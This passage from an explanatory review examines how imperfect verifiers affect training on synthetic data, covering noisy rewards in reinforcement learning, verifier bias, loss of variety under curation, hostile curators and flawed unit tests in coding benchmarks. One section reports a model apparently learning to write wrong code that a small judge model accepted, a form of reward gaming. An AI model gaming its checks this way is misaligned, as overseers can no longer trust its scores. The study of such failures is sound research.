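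### Errors that do not cancel out

Models trained on unfiltered synthetic data get worse even when most of the data is correct. Theorem 4.2 does not predict this. Its breakdown point without a filter is one half, so labels that are 40% wrong would still produce a perfect classifier. At the 2% tolerance, the eigenvalue generator was wrong about a third of the time, well below the breakdown point, but a new transformer trained on a million of its unfiltered answers scored 60.5%, against about 66% for the generator.

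The theorem assumes that errors have no pattern. Correct labels then outnumber wrong ones in every part of the data, and a classifier that averages over many examples recovers the truth. A real model, however, tends to make the same mistake each time it answers the same question, and probably similar mistakes on similar questions. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe synthetic data as a skewed distribution rather than a noisy version of the truth.

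Suppose a model answers questions on ten topics and 20% of its answers are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, 80% of the answers on every topic are correct, and a new model that learns the most common answer will be right about everything. But if the model is always right on eight topics and always gives the same wrong answer on the other two, the training data contain no correct answers on those two, and the new model will learn the mistakes however much data there is.

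The breakdown point therefore applies separately to each kind of question, and a failure on one kind may not show in the average. A verifier with an overall ψ of 0.20 might accept every wrong answer on one topic and almost none on the others. If the model is also usually wrong on that topic, the filter does nothing there, and a fixed bias like this lets the same errors through in every round.

### Noisy checks in reinforcement learning

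Reinforcement learning scores every answer instead of dropping the rejected ones. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt and the verifier gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers that score above average more likely and those below average less likely. The model changes a little at a time instead of starting again from a filtered dataset.

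Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what an unreliable verifier does to this process. If p is the probability that the model answers a particular prompt wrongly, then in their simplest case p changes over time at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. The factor J/σ is the average gap between the score of a correct answer and that of a wrong one. Everything except J is positive, so J alone decides the direction. If J is above zero, the error falls towards zero. If J is below zero, the model learns to be wrong, and if J is exactly zero, nothing changes on average.

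The title refers to their conclusion that noise changes the rate of learning but not its fate. As long as J is positive, a model trained with a noisy verifier should end up as accurate as one trained with a perfect verifier. They tested this by corrupting the verdicts on Python programming tasks used to train Qwen2.5 3B, a small language model from Alibaba. Accuracy on held-out tasks rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

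Rad and colleagues estimate that a verifier with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as much computing as a perfect one. But in their equation, verifiers with the same J can need different amounts, because σ also depends on the verifier. If a verifier accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones, reducing the error from 30% to 1% takes about 1.4 times as long as with a perfect verifier. If it accepts 75% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones, J is still 0.5 but training takes about five times as long. Near the end of training almost all answers are correct, so nearly all of the second verifier's rejections are mistakes, which obscure the few correct rejections.

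No verifier can help if the model never produces a correct answer to a prompt. In that case p is 1, the right-hand side of the equation is zero, and the model learns nothing about that prompt. Plain filtering has the same limit, which is why Amin and colleagues sent the problems their model could not solve to an outside labeller.

The theory describes average behaviour, but a real training run uses a limited number of answers per prompt, so random fluctuations may overwhelm a very small positive J. It also assumes that φ and ψ are the same for every correct or wrong answer, although Rad and colleagues note that both may change as the model changes.

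### How much noise training tolerated

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much noise training can tolerate before the damage is visible. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on the short Python tasks of the MBPP dataset, each with three tests. In their main experiment, they selected groups of answers at random, at a chosen flip rate, and inverted every test result in those groups. A flip rate of 20% gives φ = 0.8 and ψ = 0.2, so J = 0.6. They scored the trained models on 90 held-out tasks using the correct test results. The reward is essentially the average share of tests passed, and the untrained model scored 0.487.

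| Flip rate | J | Average reward late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.355 |

Up to a flip rate of 20%, the model lost less than one percentage point. With only three to six runs per setting, the uncertainty is larger than that loss, and the 95% interval at 20% ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues say they have not established a general threshold. At 40% the loss was 8.4 points, although J was still positive and the model performed much better than before training. This fits the claim that noise only slows learning, but the runs were too short to show whether the gap would eventually close. At 50%, the results varied greatly from run to run.

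Reversing every score in a group at once is a mild form of noise. The correct and reversed updates partly cancel, but on average the model still moves in the right direction, by (1 − 2 × the flip rate) times the normal amount. Flipping the results of individual answers can also change which answers in a group look best. At a 10% flip rate, Qwen3 8B ended at about 0.88 with group-level noise and between 0.85 and 0.86 with noise on individual answers or tests, though the results for individual answers and tests come from only two runs each.

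They also varied the false rejection rate (1 − φ) and the false acceptance rate separately, each from 5% to 50%, in a grid of 25 settings. The best scores fell as J fell:

- In the 14 settings where J was at least 0.45, the best score was between 0.878 and 0.906, close to the 0.900 of training with correct test results.
- In the eight settings with J between 0.20 and 0.40, it was between 0.851 and 0.895.
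- In the two settings with J = 0.10, it was 0.823 and 0.843.
- In the one setting with J = 0, it was 0.781.

This grid is weaker evidence than it looks. Every setting used the same single random seed, and the figures are the highest scores reached at any point in training, which makes unstable runs look better than they are. J was never negative, so the grid does not test whether learning reverses. Even at J = 0, the score of 0.781 is far above the untrained model's, partly because the researchers left in place a penalty for answers without a code block. That penalty taught the model to format its answers properly regardless of the test results.

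The grid also cannot show whether rejecting correct answers is worse than accepting wrong ones. Plesner and colleagues point out that, because of how they generated the noise, swapping the two error rates leaves the training signal almost unchanged. The model scored 0.896 with 50% false rejections and 5% false acceptances, and 0.878 with the rates swapped, but this difference is not evidence that either type of error is worse.

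The researchers drew random errors afresh each time a prompt came up, so a wrong answer that passed once would probably fail later. When they replaced the tests with language models that judged the code, the errors were no longer random. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score reached 0.704 early on and then declined, while the judge's scores for the answers kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct answers, so a high φ did not prevent the decline. The model may have learned to write wrong code that the smaller judge accepted, which would raise ψ during training, but one run with each judge is not enough to establish this.

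### Correcting for known error rates

Someone who knows how often a verifier is wrong can adjust its verdicts before training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops two such corrections. Both require the false rejection and false acceptance rates to sum to less than 1, which is equivalent to J being positive.

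A correct answer earns an average reward of φ and a wrong one an average of ψ. The first correction, called backward correction, subtracts ψ from the reward and divides by J:

corrected reward = (reward − ψ)/J

With φ = 0.90 and ψ = 0.20, an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and a rejected one gets −0.2/0.7, or about −0.29. A correct answer then averages 0.90 × 1.14 − 0.10 × 0.29 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.20 × 1.14 − 0.80 × 0.29 = 0, exactly as with a perfect verifier. But individual rewards vary more as J shrinks. When J = 0.1, the correction magnifies every random error tenfold.

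The second, called forward correction, needs only φ. It weights every accepted answer by 1 − φ and every rejected answer by −φ. A correct answer's average weight is φ(1 − φ) − (1 − φ)φ = 0, and a wrong answer's is ψ(1 − φ) − (1 − ψ)φ = −J. On average, the training does not push correct answers up or down, and it makes wrong ones less likely.

If the error rates are constant, uncorrected noise does not change the average direction of training, although Cai and colleagues argue that it biases the training. By their own formula, the average reward is J times the true reward plus a constant. Adding the same constant to every answer's reward does not affect the average update in this type of training, so the average uncorrected update is already J times the correct one, in agreement with Rad and colleagues. GRPO's standardisation would cancel the backward correction completely, so Cai and colleagues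 had to apply their corrections after that step. Any benefit from correcting constant noise must come from changing the size or variability of the updates.

Their results are still better than this argument suggests. In one experiment, they trained small models on mathematics with a rule-based checker, which often rejects correct answers written in an unusual form. A small language model rechecked a random sample of the rejections to estimate φ during training. For each of the four models, combining the rechecks with the forward correction beat the uncorrected checker by an average of 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points. Training with a language model as the only judge gave worse results than the rule-based checker every time, and left Llama-3.2-3B at 8.7%, below the 12.6% it scored before training.

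The hardest test dropped the assumption that the verifier's error rates are constant. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats, but 45% of correct answers in awkward ones. Although J was positive for both ordinary formats (0.75) and awkward ones (0.35), uncorrected training reduced the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%. The two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%.

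This is a counterexample to the rule that learning succeeds whenever J is positive. One possible explanation is that the verifier rewarded format more than correctness. Correct answers in an ordinary format passed 40 points more often than correct answers in an awkward format, which passed only 35 points more often than wrong answers. The verifier also always gave identical answers to the same problem the same verdict, right or wrong, whereas Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time. The experiment covers only one small model and does not show which of these differences was responsible.

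All of this depends on measuring φ and ψ correctly. Cai and colleagues cite a study in which more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct, and they present this as a false rejection rate. But the figure is the share of rejections that were mistaken, which also depends on p. In the worked example at the start of this section, the verifier rejects 70 correct samples and 240 wrong ones, so about 23% of its rejections are mistaken, although it rejects only 10% of correct samples. Measuring φ and ψ requires checking a random sample of the model's outputs, including both accepted and rejected ones.

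### How the two thresholds fit together

Filtering has a breakdown point that depends on p, whereas the rule for reinforcement learning depends only on the sign of J. The two are closely related, since

p* = 1/2 + J/(2(φ + ψ))

so p* is above one half exactly when J is positive. But they answer different questions. J shows whether a round of checking improves the odds of a correct answer, and p* shows whether correct answers are in the majority after one round.

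Which of these matters depends on how the next model learns. A model that copies the proportions in its training data benefits from any improvement in the odds, even if most of the data are still wrong, and can build on it in the next round. A model that always learns the most common answer, like Feng and colleagues' linear classifier, needs correct answers to be in the majority from the first round. Otherwise it will never produce a correct answer again, so no later filter can recover one. The table compares the two learners on questions with two possible answers.

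| φ | ψ | J | p* | p at the start | Error after 1, 2 and 3 rounds if the model copies proportions | If the model learns the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 30% | 8.7%, 2.1%, 0.5% | always right |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 85% | 56%, 22%, 6% | always wrong |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 30% | 39%, 49%, 59% | always right |

Neither condition implies the other. In the second row J is positive, but the model starts above the breakdown point, so the patient learner recovers and the one that follows the majority does not. In the third row the verifier accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, yet the model is right often enough at the start that the majority is still correct after one round, while a model that copies proportions gets steadily worse.

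Language models probably fall between the two. They can copy proportions when they sample words from the learned probabilities, and they come closer to the most common answer when they always choose the most probable word. Reinforcement learning behaves more like the patient learner, because it shifts the probabilities gradually and rechecks new answers at each step. Most real questions also have many possible wrong answers, so a correct answer can be the most common one even when most of the data are wrong, but this advantage disappears if the model keeps making the same mistake.

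In practice J must exceed zero by some margin, because training also loses accuracy, and the margin depends on the method. In the eigenvalue experiment, a transformer trained from scratch overtook its generator only when J reached about 0.46. Plesner and colleagues continued training an existing model, and a J of 0.2 was enough for a large improvement. The two figures are not directly comparable because the tasks and models differ, but training from scratch probably needs a better verifier, since the new model must first relearn everything the old one could do.

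## Systematic bias and loss of variety under a fixed verifier

Random verifier mistakes mostly just slow a training loop down, as long as the verifier still favours correct samples, but consistent mistakes do not cancel out. If a reviewer has the wrong year in mind for a battle, every round of filtering removes some of the samples with the right year, and more rounds make the model more likely to give the wrong one. Verifier bias is the fixed distance between what a verifier treats as correct and the truth, and it determines what the model converges to.

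### A verifier with a fixed belief

Yi and colleagues studied verifier bias in linear regression, where a model predicts a number y by multiplying each of several inputs x by a coefficient and adding the results. In the real data, y is generated with the true coefficients θ*, plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the coefficients from real data, and no real data are used after that. In each round, the current model generates y values for chosen inputs, the verifier accepts or rejects each pair of x and y, and the next model is trained on the accepted pairs.

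The verifier has a rough idea of the coefficients. It believes that they lie within a distance r of a point θc, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center", and they assume that the true coefficients do lie within that distance. It accepts a pair if

|y − x·θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc

which means that y is no further from the verifier's own prediction than its uncertainty r and an allowance for noise, σc, would explain. The verifier only answers yes or no and does not have to state θc or r, just as an experienced reviewer may be unable to write down the standard behind a judgement. The distance between θc and θ* is the verifier's bias, and a smaller r makes the verifier stricter.

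For example, suppose a model estimates an average whose true value is 0, and its samples follow a bell curve around its current estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier accepts anything between −0.7 and 1.3, a range centered on 0.3. If the model's estimate starts at exactly 0, the verifier rejects about 24% of the samples for being too low and 10% for being too high. The accepted samples average 0.21, which becomes the next estimate. The estimate keeps rising until it settles at 0.3, where the verifier rejects equal shares at both ends, even though the accepted range contains the true value.

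Without a verifier, the estimate drifts at random, like the mean of the refitted bell curve in the earlier worked case. Larger samples reduce the random errors but cannot undo those of earlier rounds. Filtering turns the update into a contraction, which brings the model closer to one fixed point in every round.

When a verifier checks for mistakes in only one direction, the model has no stable point to settle at. Yi and colleagues prove that if the accepted range has an upper limit but no lower one, the estimate keeps falling indefinitely. By the same logic, a reviewer who rejects answers for being too long but never for being too short would push the model towards ever shorter answers.

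### What one round gains and costs

Theorem 3.1 splits the model's expected squared error after one round of filtering into three parts. Synthetic variance is the random error from training on a limited number of accepted samples. Verification variance is what remains of the first model's random error, which came from its limited real data. Verification bias is the average shift towards θc. In the one-number case, the error as a multiple of σ² is approximately

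m₂/n₁ + m₂²/n₀ + m₁²

where n₀ is the number of real data points and n₁ the number of accepted samples. The filter leaves a share m₂ of the samples' variance and shifts their average by m₁ standard deviations. The error before the round is 1/n₀.

With 100 real data points, the starting error is 0.01. If the verifier accepts values from −1 to 1, a range centered on the truth, m₁ is 0 and m₂ is about 0.29. With 1,000 accepted samples, the error falls to about 0.0011, roughly what 780 more real data points would have achieved. If the range runs from −0.7 to 1.3 instead, the error rises to about 0.047, nearly all of it from bias. The same biased verifier would still help a model that started much further from the truth.

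Even a perfect verifier and unlimited synthetic samples do not remove all of the error in one round. The first error term disappears, but the second remains because the filter removes only part of the original error each time.

### Many rounds

Theorem 4.1 covers repeated rounds. There is a constant ρ between 0 and 1 such that, after k rounds, the expected squared distance between the model and the verifier's belief is at most

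ρ^(2k) × D₀ + dσ² × Σ ρ^(2(k−j)−1)/n_j

where D₀ is the expected squared distance at the start, d is the number of coefficients, n_j is the number of accepted samples per coefficient in round j, and the sum runs over all rounds so far. The first term is the starting distance, which shrinks in every round. The second is the random error from each round, and later rounds shrink the errors of earlier ones too. With ρ = 0.8 and the same n every time, the second term never exceeds about 2.2 × dσ²/n. Without a verifier, the random errors would simply add up, to 100 × dσ²/n after 100 rounds. If the number of accepted samples grows without limit, the model converges to θc exactly.

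The final error equals the verifier's bias, however strict the verifier is. Strictness only affects how quickly the model reaches that error. Yi and colleagues find that an unbiased verifier leads the model to the truth, a mildly biased one improves it for a while before the gains stop or reverse, and a strongly biased one leaves it worse than it started. They call the last case collapse, which they define as a long-run error above the starting error. This failure differs from the failure of loops without a verifier because the model is stable and may be very consistent.

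### An example that improves and then declines

In one version of the one-number case, analysed in *Spend Wisely* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), the verifier accepts a sample with probability exp(−x²/(2κ²)), where x is the sample's distance from the preferred value and κ sets how lenient the verifier is. Each round then multiplies the model's distance from that value by the same factor, 1/(1 + σ²/κ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the model's samples. If κ = 2σ, the factor is 0.8.

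Suppose the truth is 0, the verifier prefers 0.3 and the model starts at −1. The table leaves out random error.

| Round | Model's estimate | Distance from the verifier's belief | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.53 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 4 | −0.23 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 6 | −0.04 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

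The model almost reaches the truth around rounds 6 and 7, because the truth lies between its starting point and the verifier's belief. It then moves away and ends at 0.3, still much closer to the truth than where it began. A model that started at −0.2 would also pass close to the truth, but it would end up farther from it than it started.

The decline does not show up in the verifier's acceptance rate. When the samples have a standard deviation of 1, this rate rises from 76% in the first round to 88% by round 6, and then to 89%. Anyone using it to measure progress would see steady improvement and no reason to stop at round 7.

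In the same example, suppose the verifier makes random mistakes by accepting half of the samples without looking at them, and judges the rest as before. The model still ends at 0.3, but near the end it keeps about 91% of its distance from 0.3 in each round instead of 80%, so it needs more than twice as many rounds to close the same gap.

The one-dimensional case probably exaggerates how large the reversal usually is. With many coefficients, the model's starting error and the verifier's bias will often point in unrelated directions. Suppose the two are at right angles, the model starts at a distance of 1 from the truth, and the verifier's bias is 0.3. If the model moves in a straight line towards the verifier's belief, its distance from the truth falls to a minimum of 0.29 and ends at 0.30, which would look like a plateau on a graph.

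### Experiments with regression, digits and summaries

Yi and colleagues first simulated the regression. With eight coefficients, 100 real data points and 800 synthetic ones, a single round helped when the verifier's bias was small and hurt when it was large, and the switch came about where the theorem predicted. They then ran the loop for 60 rounds while the sample grew from 100 to 5,500. With a bias of 1, the model converged to the verifier's belief instead of the true coefficients, and it did so faster with a stricter verifier. With no bias, the filtered loop did better than the unfiltered one throughout. These simulations mainly confirm the mathematics, since they satisfy its assumptions.

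The second experiment used handwritten digits. The generator, a small image model, learned from only 500 real images. In each round, a classifier estimated how likely each synthetic image was to be real, and the next model trained on the top 10% for each digit. The Fréchet Inception Distance measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real images, so lower is better. After 40 rounds, the best filtered loop scored 21.17, against 17.56 for a model trained on 60,000 real images. Loops without a verifier got much worse.

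The generator saw only 500 images, but the verifier in the strongest runs had trained on all 60,000, and information from those images reached the generator through the verifier's choices. Verifiers trained on fewer real images gave smaller gains, and the weakest ones led to an early plateau or a decline. This fits the theory, but a weak classifier may make more random mistakes as well as being more biased, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

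The text experiment used the set-up of Feng and colleagues' experiment on news summaries, but ran for 15 rounds instead of one, with the much smaller SmolLM2 (135 million parameters) as the generator. In each round, the model was trained on the one-eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Its score on new articles rose and then levelled off. Without the filter, the score fluctuated around its starting value.

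The verifier in this experiment had the reference answers and used the same measure of word overlap as the test. The verifier had no bias relative to the test, so the experiment cannot show what a biased verifier does to a language model. The regression experiment is the only one of the three in which the researchers set the bias and observed where the loop ended.

Yi and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit. Their theory assumes one true set of coefficients, but a domain such as ordinary language may have no single true model.

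### Declines with other causes

A loop can improve and then decline even with an unbiased verifier. Yang and colleagues studied how much data to use in each round of a loop that accepts samples according to a reward. They proved that if the amount stays constant, there is at least a one in four chance that the model falls short of the best possible reward by a fixed margin, no matter how many rounds it trains for. The margin depends on the size of each round's dataset, because every round adds new random error. In their one-number model, the best plan is to increase the dataset by a factor of 1 + σ²/κ² each round, which is a 25% increase in the example above.

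They tested this by training an image model to remove noise from pictures of digits, with a reward based on how closely the cleaned picture matched the real one. Loops with a constant amount of data at first kept up with those whose data grew, then levelled off and eventually got worse. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, meaning the model learned the peculiarities of a small training set. At the lower of two noise levels, the constant loops ended with quality scores between 42.75 and 44.18, compared with 40.92 before the loop and 44.84 when the data grew exponentially.

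The reward in this experiment compared each output with the correct picture, so verifier bias cannot explain the decline. A similar curve in a real training run could come from bias, overfitting or both. Increasing the amount of accepted data could help tell them apart, because it should reduce overfitting but would make the model reproduce a verifier's bias more precisely.

Increasing the amount of data also worked better in the other experiment, which used the language model Llama 3 8B on school mathematics. On problems with one added clause, accuracy rose from 35% to 47% when the amount of data grew exponentially, but to at most 42% when it stayed constant. The filter checked only the final answers, not the reasoning.

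### Selection removes variety

Yi and colleagues' theory tracks the centre of the model's output but not its spread, because each new model generates samples with the same amount of noise as the last. Real generative models learn the spread as well. In Yang and colleagues' one-number case, the accepted samples have 80% of the variance of the samples the model produced. If the next model also learned its variance from them, the variance after k rounds would be 1/(1 + k/4) of the original, or 29% after ten rounds and 4% after a hundred.

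The model's samples become less varied even when the verifier's preferred value is exactly right. The loss of variety also weakens the correction, because it gives the verifier less to choose from. With a shrinking spread, the model in the example would be 0.37 from the verifier's belief after ten rounds, instead of 0.14.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed this kind of selection for any preference. Their starting point was the image generator Midjourney, which offers a user four images for each prompt. The user picks one to enlarge, and the enlarged images went into a public dataset called JourneyDB. In their model of this process, the generator draws K samples and a person picks sample x_k with probability

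e^r(x_k) / (e^r(x_1) + … + e^r(x_K))

where the reward r(x) measures how much people like x. The next model trains on the picked samples only. Better-liked samples are more likely to be picked, but none is certain to be.

The average of e^r, where r is the reward, provably rises in every round by at least a constant times the variance of e^r, until that variance is gone. The loop converges to the starting model restricted to the outputs with the highest possible reward, so all other outputs disappear, including those that people liked almost as much.

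Suppose a generator draws half its pictures in each of two styles, and people prefer the first style by one unit of reward, so they pick it 73% of the time when offered one picture of each. If each round retrains the generator on the pictures people pick from random pairs of its output, the first style's share rises from 50% to 62%, 72% and 82% over the first three rounds, and reaches 99.7% after ten. The calculation is the same whether each person picks the second style 27% of the time or 27% of people always pick it. If 27% of people always pick it, more than a quarter of users end up with almost no pictures in the style they prefer.

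When K is very large, t rounds of selection have the same effect as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train models on people's ratings, with a penalty of 1/t for departing from the original model, so the penalty weakens with each round. A small K slows the change, because no output can become more than K times as common in one round. Ferbach and colleagues assume a fixed reward, so their analysis leaves out any change in people's preferences as the output changes.

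They tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as planes and cats. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 selected ones. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that an image showed a plane, the output collapsed to planes within ten rounds. In a more realistic test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whatever class it chose. This reward isn't tied to any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became increasingly uneven.

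Ferbach and colleagues suspect a similar effect in public datasets. The documentation of one image dataset warns that its raters were mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The raters' taste would then affect later models without anyone deciding that it should.

### Adding real data

Adding reference data from outside the loop in every round limits how far selection can shift the model. In Ferbach and colleagues' version, each round uses λ selected synthetic samples for every real one. The average reward still rises above that of the real data, but the model stays within a fixed distance of the real distribution if λ is less than 1/(K − 1), where K is the number of samples in each choice. With four images per choice, there must be fewer than one selected image for every three real ones.

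Their mixing rule also limits how rare any kind of output can become. A fraction 1/(1 + λ) of the training data is real, so a model that fits its data exactly produces every kind of output at least 1/(1 + λ) times as often as it occurs in the real data. With one selected sample for every two real ones, a kind of image that makes up 10% of the real data cannot fall below 6.7% of the output. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with this ratio, the classes stayed roughly even, while the reward rose and then levelled off. In the example with two styles, equal amounts of real and selected data would hold the favoured style at about 61% instead of letting it take over.

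Real data also reduce the effect of a biased verifier. In the one-number example, if real data made up 20% of every round, the model would settle at about 0.13 instead of 0.30, and at 50% it would settle at 0.05. The error does not reach zero, because the verifier still biases the model in every round.

Ferbach and colleagues also improved the stability result of Bertrand and colleagues for loops without selection. If the model type can represent the real data exactly, the loop is stable at any ratio λ of synthetic to real data, and each round multiplies the error by λ/(1 + λ). With selection, the best fit to the real data is no longer a fixed point.

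### Hostile selection

The people who select the data may not want the model to improve. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, considered a company that hires people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. Some users choose by a hostile reward and the rest by the genuine one. The average genuine reward still rises if the covariance between the two rewards is positive, meaning that hostile users tend to pick things that ordinary users also like. If the covariance is negative, this guarantee fails and the average genuine reward may fall or oscillate.

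The attack can fail even when the covariance is negative, because the honest users' choices still have the opposite effect. In the example with two styles, hostile users who prefer the second style as strongly as honest users prefer the first must make up more than half of all users to reverse the trend. If they always pick the second style, about 32% is enough.

Wei and Zhang also conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defence. Their proof gives only a lower limit on the reward, and this limit can fall below the reward of the real data when the covariance is negative. The proof therefore shows that real data do not guarantee protection, but not that harm occurs. Real data would still provide the floor described above, so hostile users could not remove a type of output that the real data contain.

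### Models that learn from each other

Selection can also backfire when everyone means well. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that train on real data, on their own output and on each other's output, some of it selected by people. They proved that the pair settles at a stable point if real data make up a large enough share of each round, but the proof relies on assumptions about the training objective that neural networks do not strictly satisfy. They then examined how giving one model more selected data affects the stable point.

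Selected data can improve a model directly but still make it worse overall because of feedback through another model. Suppose selection raises the quality that people want in a caption-writing model by one unit, but also makes the captions one unit less detailed. An image model trains on those captions, and the captions people write for its images feed back into the first model. If each unit of lost detail returns as a loss of 1.5 units of the wanted quality, the net effect is 1 − 1.5, a loss of half a unit. Zhang and colleagues give a more elaborate example with the same result. However, the links between the two models in their example are so strong that repeated retraining would overshoot the stable point by more each time instead of settling. The simpler example does settle, so the net loss does not depend on this instability.

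In a simulation of two models, giving one more selected data improved that model but made the other worse when the two were strongly linked. Another experiment used two image generators, one selected for warm colours and the other for cool ones. Raising the share of selected data for the warm-colour model from 50% to 60% improved its score when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, and lowered its score when more did.

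The second result is less surprising given that the two models had opposite goals, so some of the added data had probably been chosen for the wrong colour. The extra data also reduced the share of real data from 50% to 40%. The experiment shows that selection by several groups with different aims can cancel out, which is likely on the open web. It gives weaker support for the claim that well-aimed selection can defeat itself.

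### Whether a perfectly accurate verifier can narrow a model

A perfectly accurate verifier can still narrow a model, but accuracy alone is not the cause. Ferbach and colleagues' theorem implies that if a verifier accepts every correct answer, rejects every wrong one and applies no other criterion, the loop converges to the starting model restricted to correct answers, with their relative proportions unchanged. For example, a model that gives three different correct proofs 50%, 25% and 5% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time, ends up giving the three correct proofs 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25% of the time.

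The theorem assumes unlimited samples. If each round uses only 16 accepted proofs, there is about a 36% chance that the rarest one is missing from the first set. If it is missing, it will not come back unless the model has learned it elsewhere. In an extreme case, Briesch and colleagues' model collapsed to a single point even though its logical expressions were all correct.

The mix of questions can also become less varied. If a model solves 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones, and starts with equal numbers of each, three quarters of the accepted solutions will be for easy problems. When the model also writes the problems, this imbalance grows. With constant success rates, easy problems would make up 90% of the accepted data after two rounds and 96% after three, even though every accepted solution would be correct.

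Many verifiers are also more selective than correctness requires. A verifier that keeps only the best tenth of the samples, or those it rates most convincing, rejects correct samples because others look better, so the next model trains on less varied data. Yi and colleagues kept the top 10% of images separately for each digit, because the digits that are easiest to draw would otherwise have dominated the selection. This quota kept every digit in each round but did not protect unusual ways of writing a digit, and they attribute part of the final plateau to a verifier that rejected too many of the harder variants.

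## Automated verifiers and errors shared with the generator

People cannot read millions of synthetic samples, so developers leave much of the checking to programs and models. These automated verifiers differ in how much they share with the generator. A proof checker applies fixed rules of logic that do not depend on training data. A set of tests is also a fixed program, but a person or a model has to write it for each task. A separately trained judge has probably learned from much of the same text as the generator, and a model that checks its own answers uses the same parameters that produced them. Verifiers that share less with the generator are less likely to repeat its mistakes, but they usually work only on narrow kinds of output.

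### Proof checkers and compilers

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run, and rejects programs that break the rules of the language. It checks only the program's form, so a function that should average a list of numbers but divides by the wrong count still compiles. Every correct program compiles, so φ is 1, but ψ can be high because many wrong programs compile too.

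A proof checker is much stricter. It confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic and earlier results, so ψ is almost zero and the breakdown point is almost 1. But it can't catch mistakes in the formal statement, which are easy to make. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because the natural numbers have no negatives. Someone who forgets this can prove something other than what they meant. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, for instance by requiring a number to be both above 3 and below 2, any conclusion follows and the checker accepts the proof.

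Many filters for mathematics check only the final answer. Suppose a model reasons soundly to the correct answer on 40 out of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 60. About 15 of the guesses will be correct, so the filter will accept about 55 solutions, and about 27% of them will contain flawed reasoning that the next model will learn. *Stabilizing Iterative Self-Training with Verified Reasoning via Symbolic Recursive Self-Alignment* (Zhang, 2026) proposes checking every reasoning step with a symbolic program to exclude lucky guesses. This can work only for steps that a program can express, such as arithmetic.

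### Unit tests

A unit test runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so passing shows only that the code works on those inputs. If the tests for a sorting function never include a repeated number, a version that sorts correctly but deletes repeats will pass. Tests can also reject correct code, and OpenAI has measured how often this happens in two well-known benchmarks.

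SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks based on real problems that users reported in open-source software. A model gets the report and the code, and its fix has to pass tests it cannot see. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them:

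- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the description did not specify. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct fix with any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functions. One description covers a single bug, but the tests also check the fixes for two others.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

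The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. It was bound to find mostly false rejections, because it started from tasks that a model often failed. Tests that accept wrong code would be more common among the tasks the model passed, which the audit left out.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark the company had recommended as a replacement. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken tasks. Human engineers who reviewed the same 286 found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the full set and puts the share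 of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. That count is one person's and leaves out tests that are too easy to pass.

The two groups of reviewers differed most on weak tests, which let incomplete fixes through. The engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. False acceptances are harder to notice than false rejections because the model appears to succeed instead of failing.

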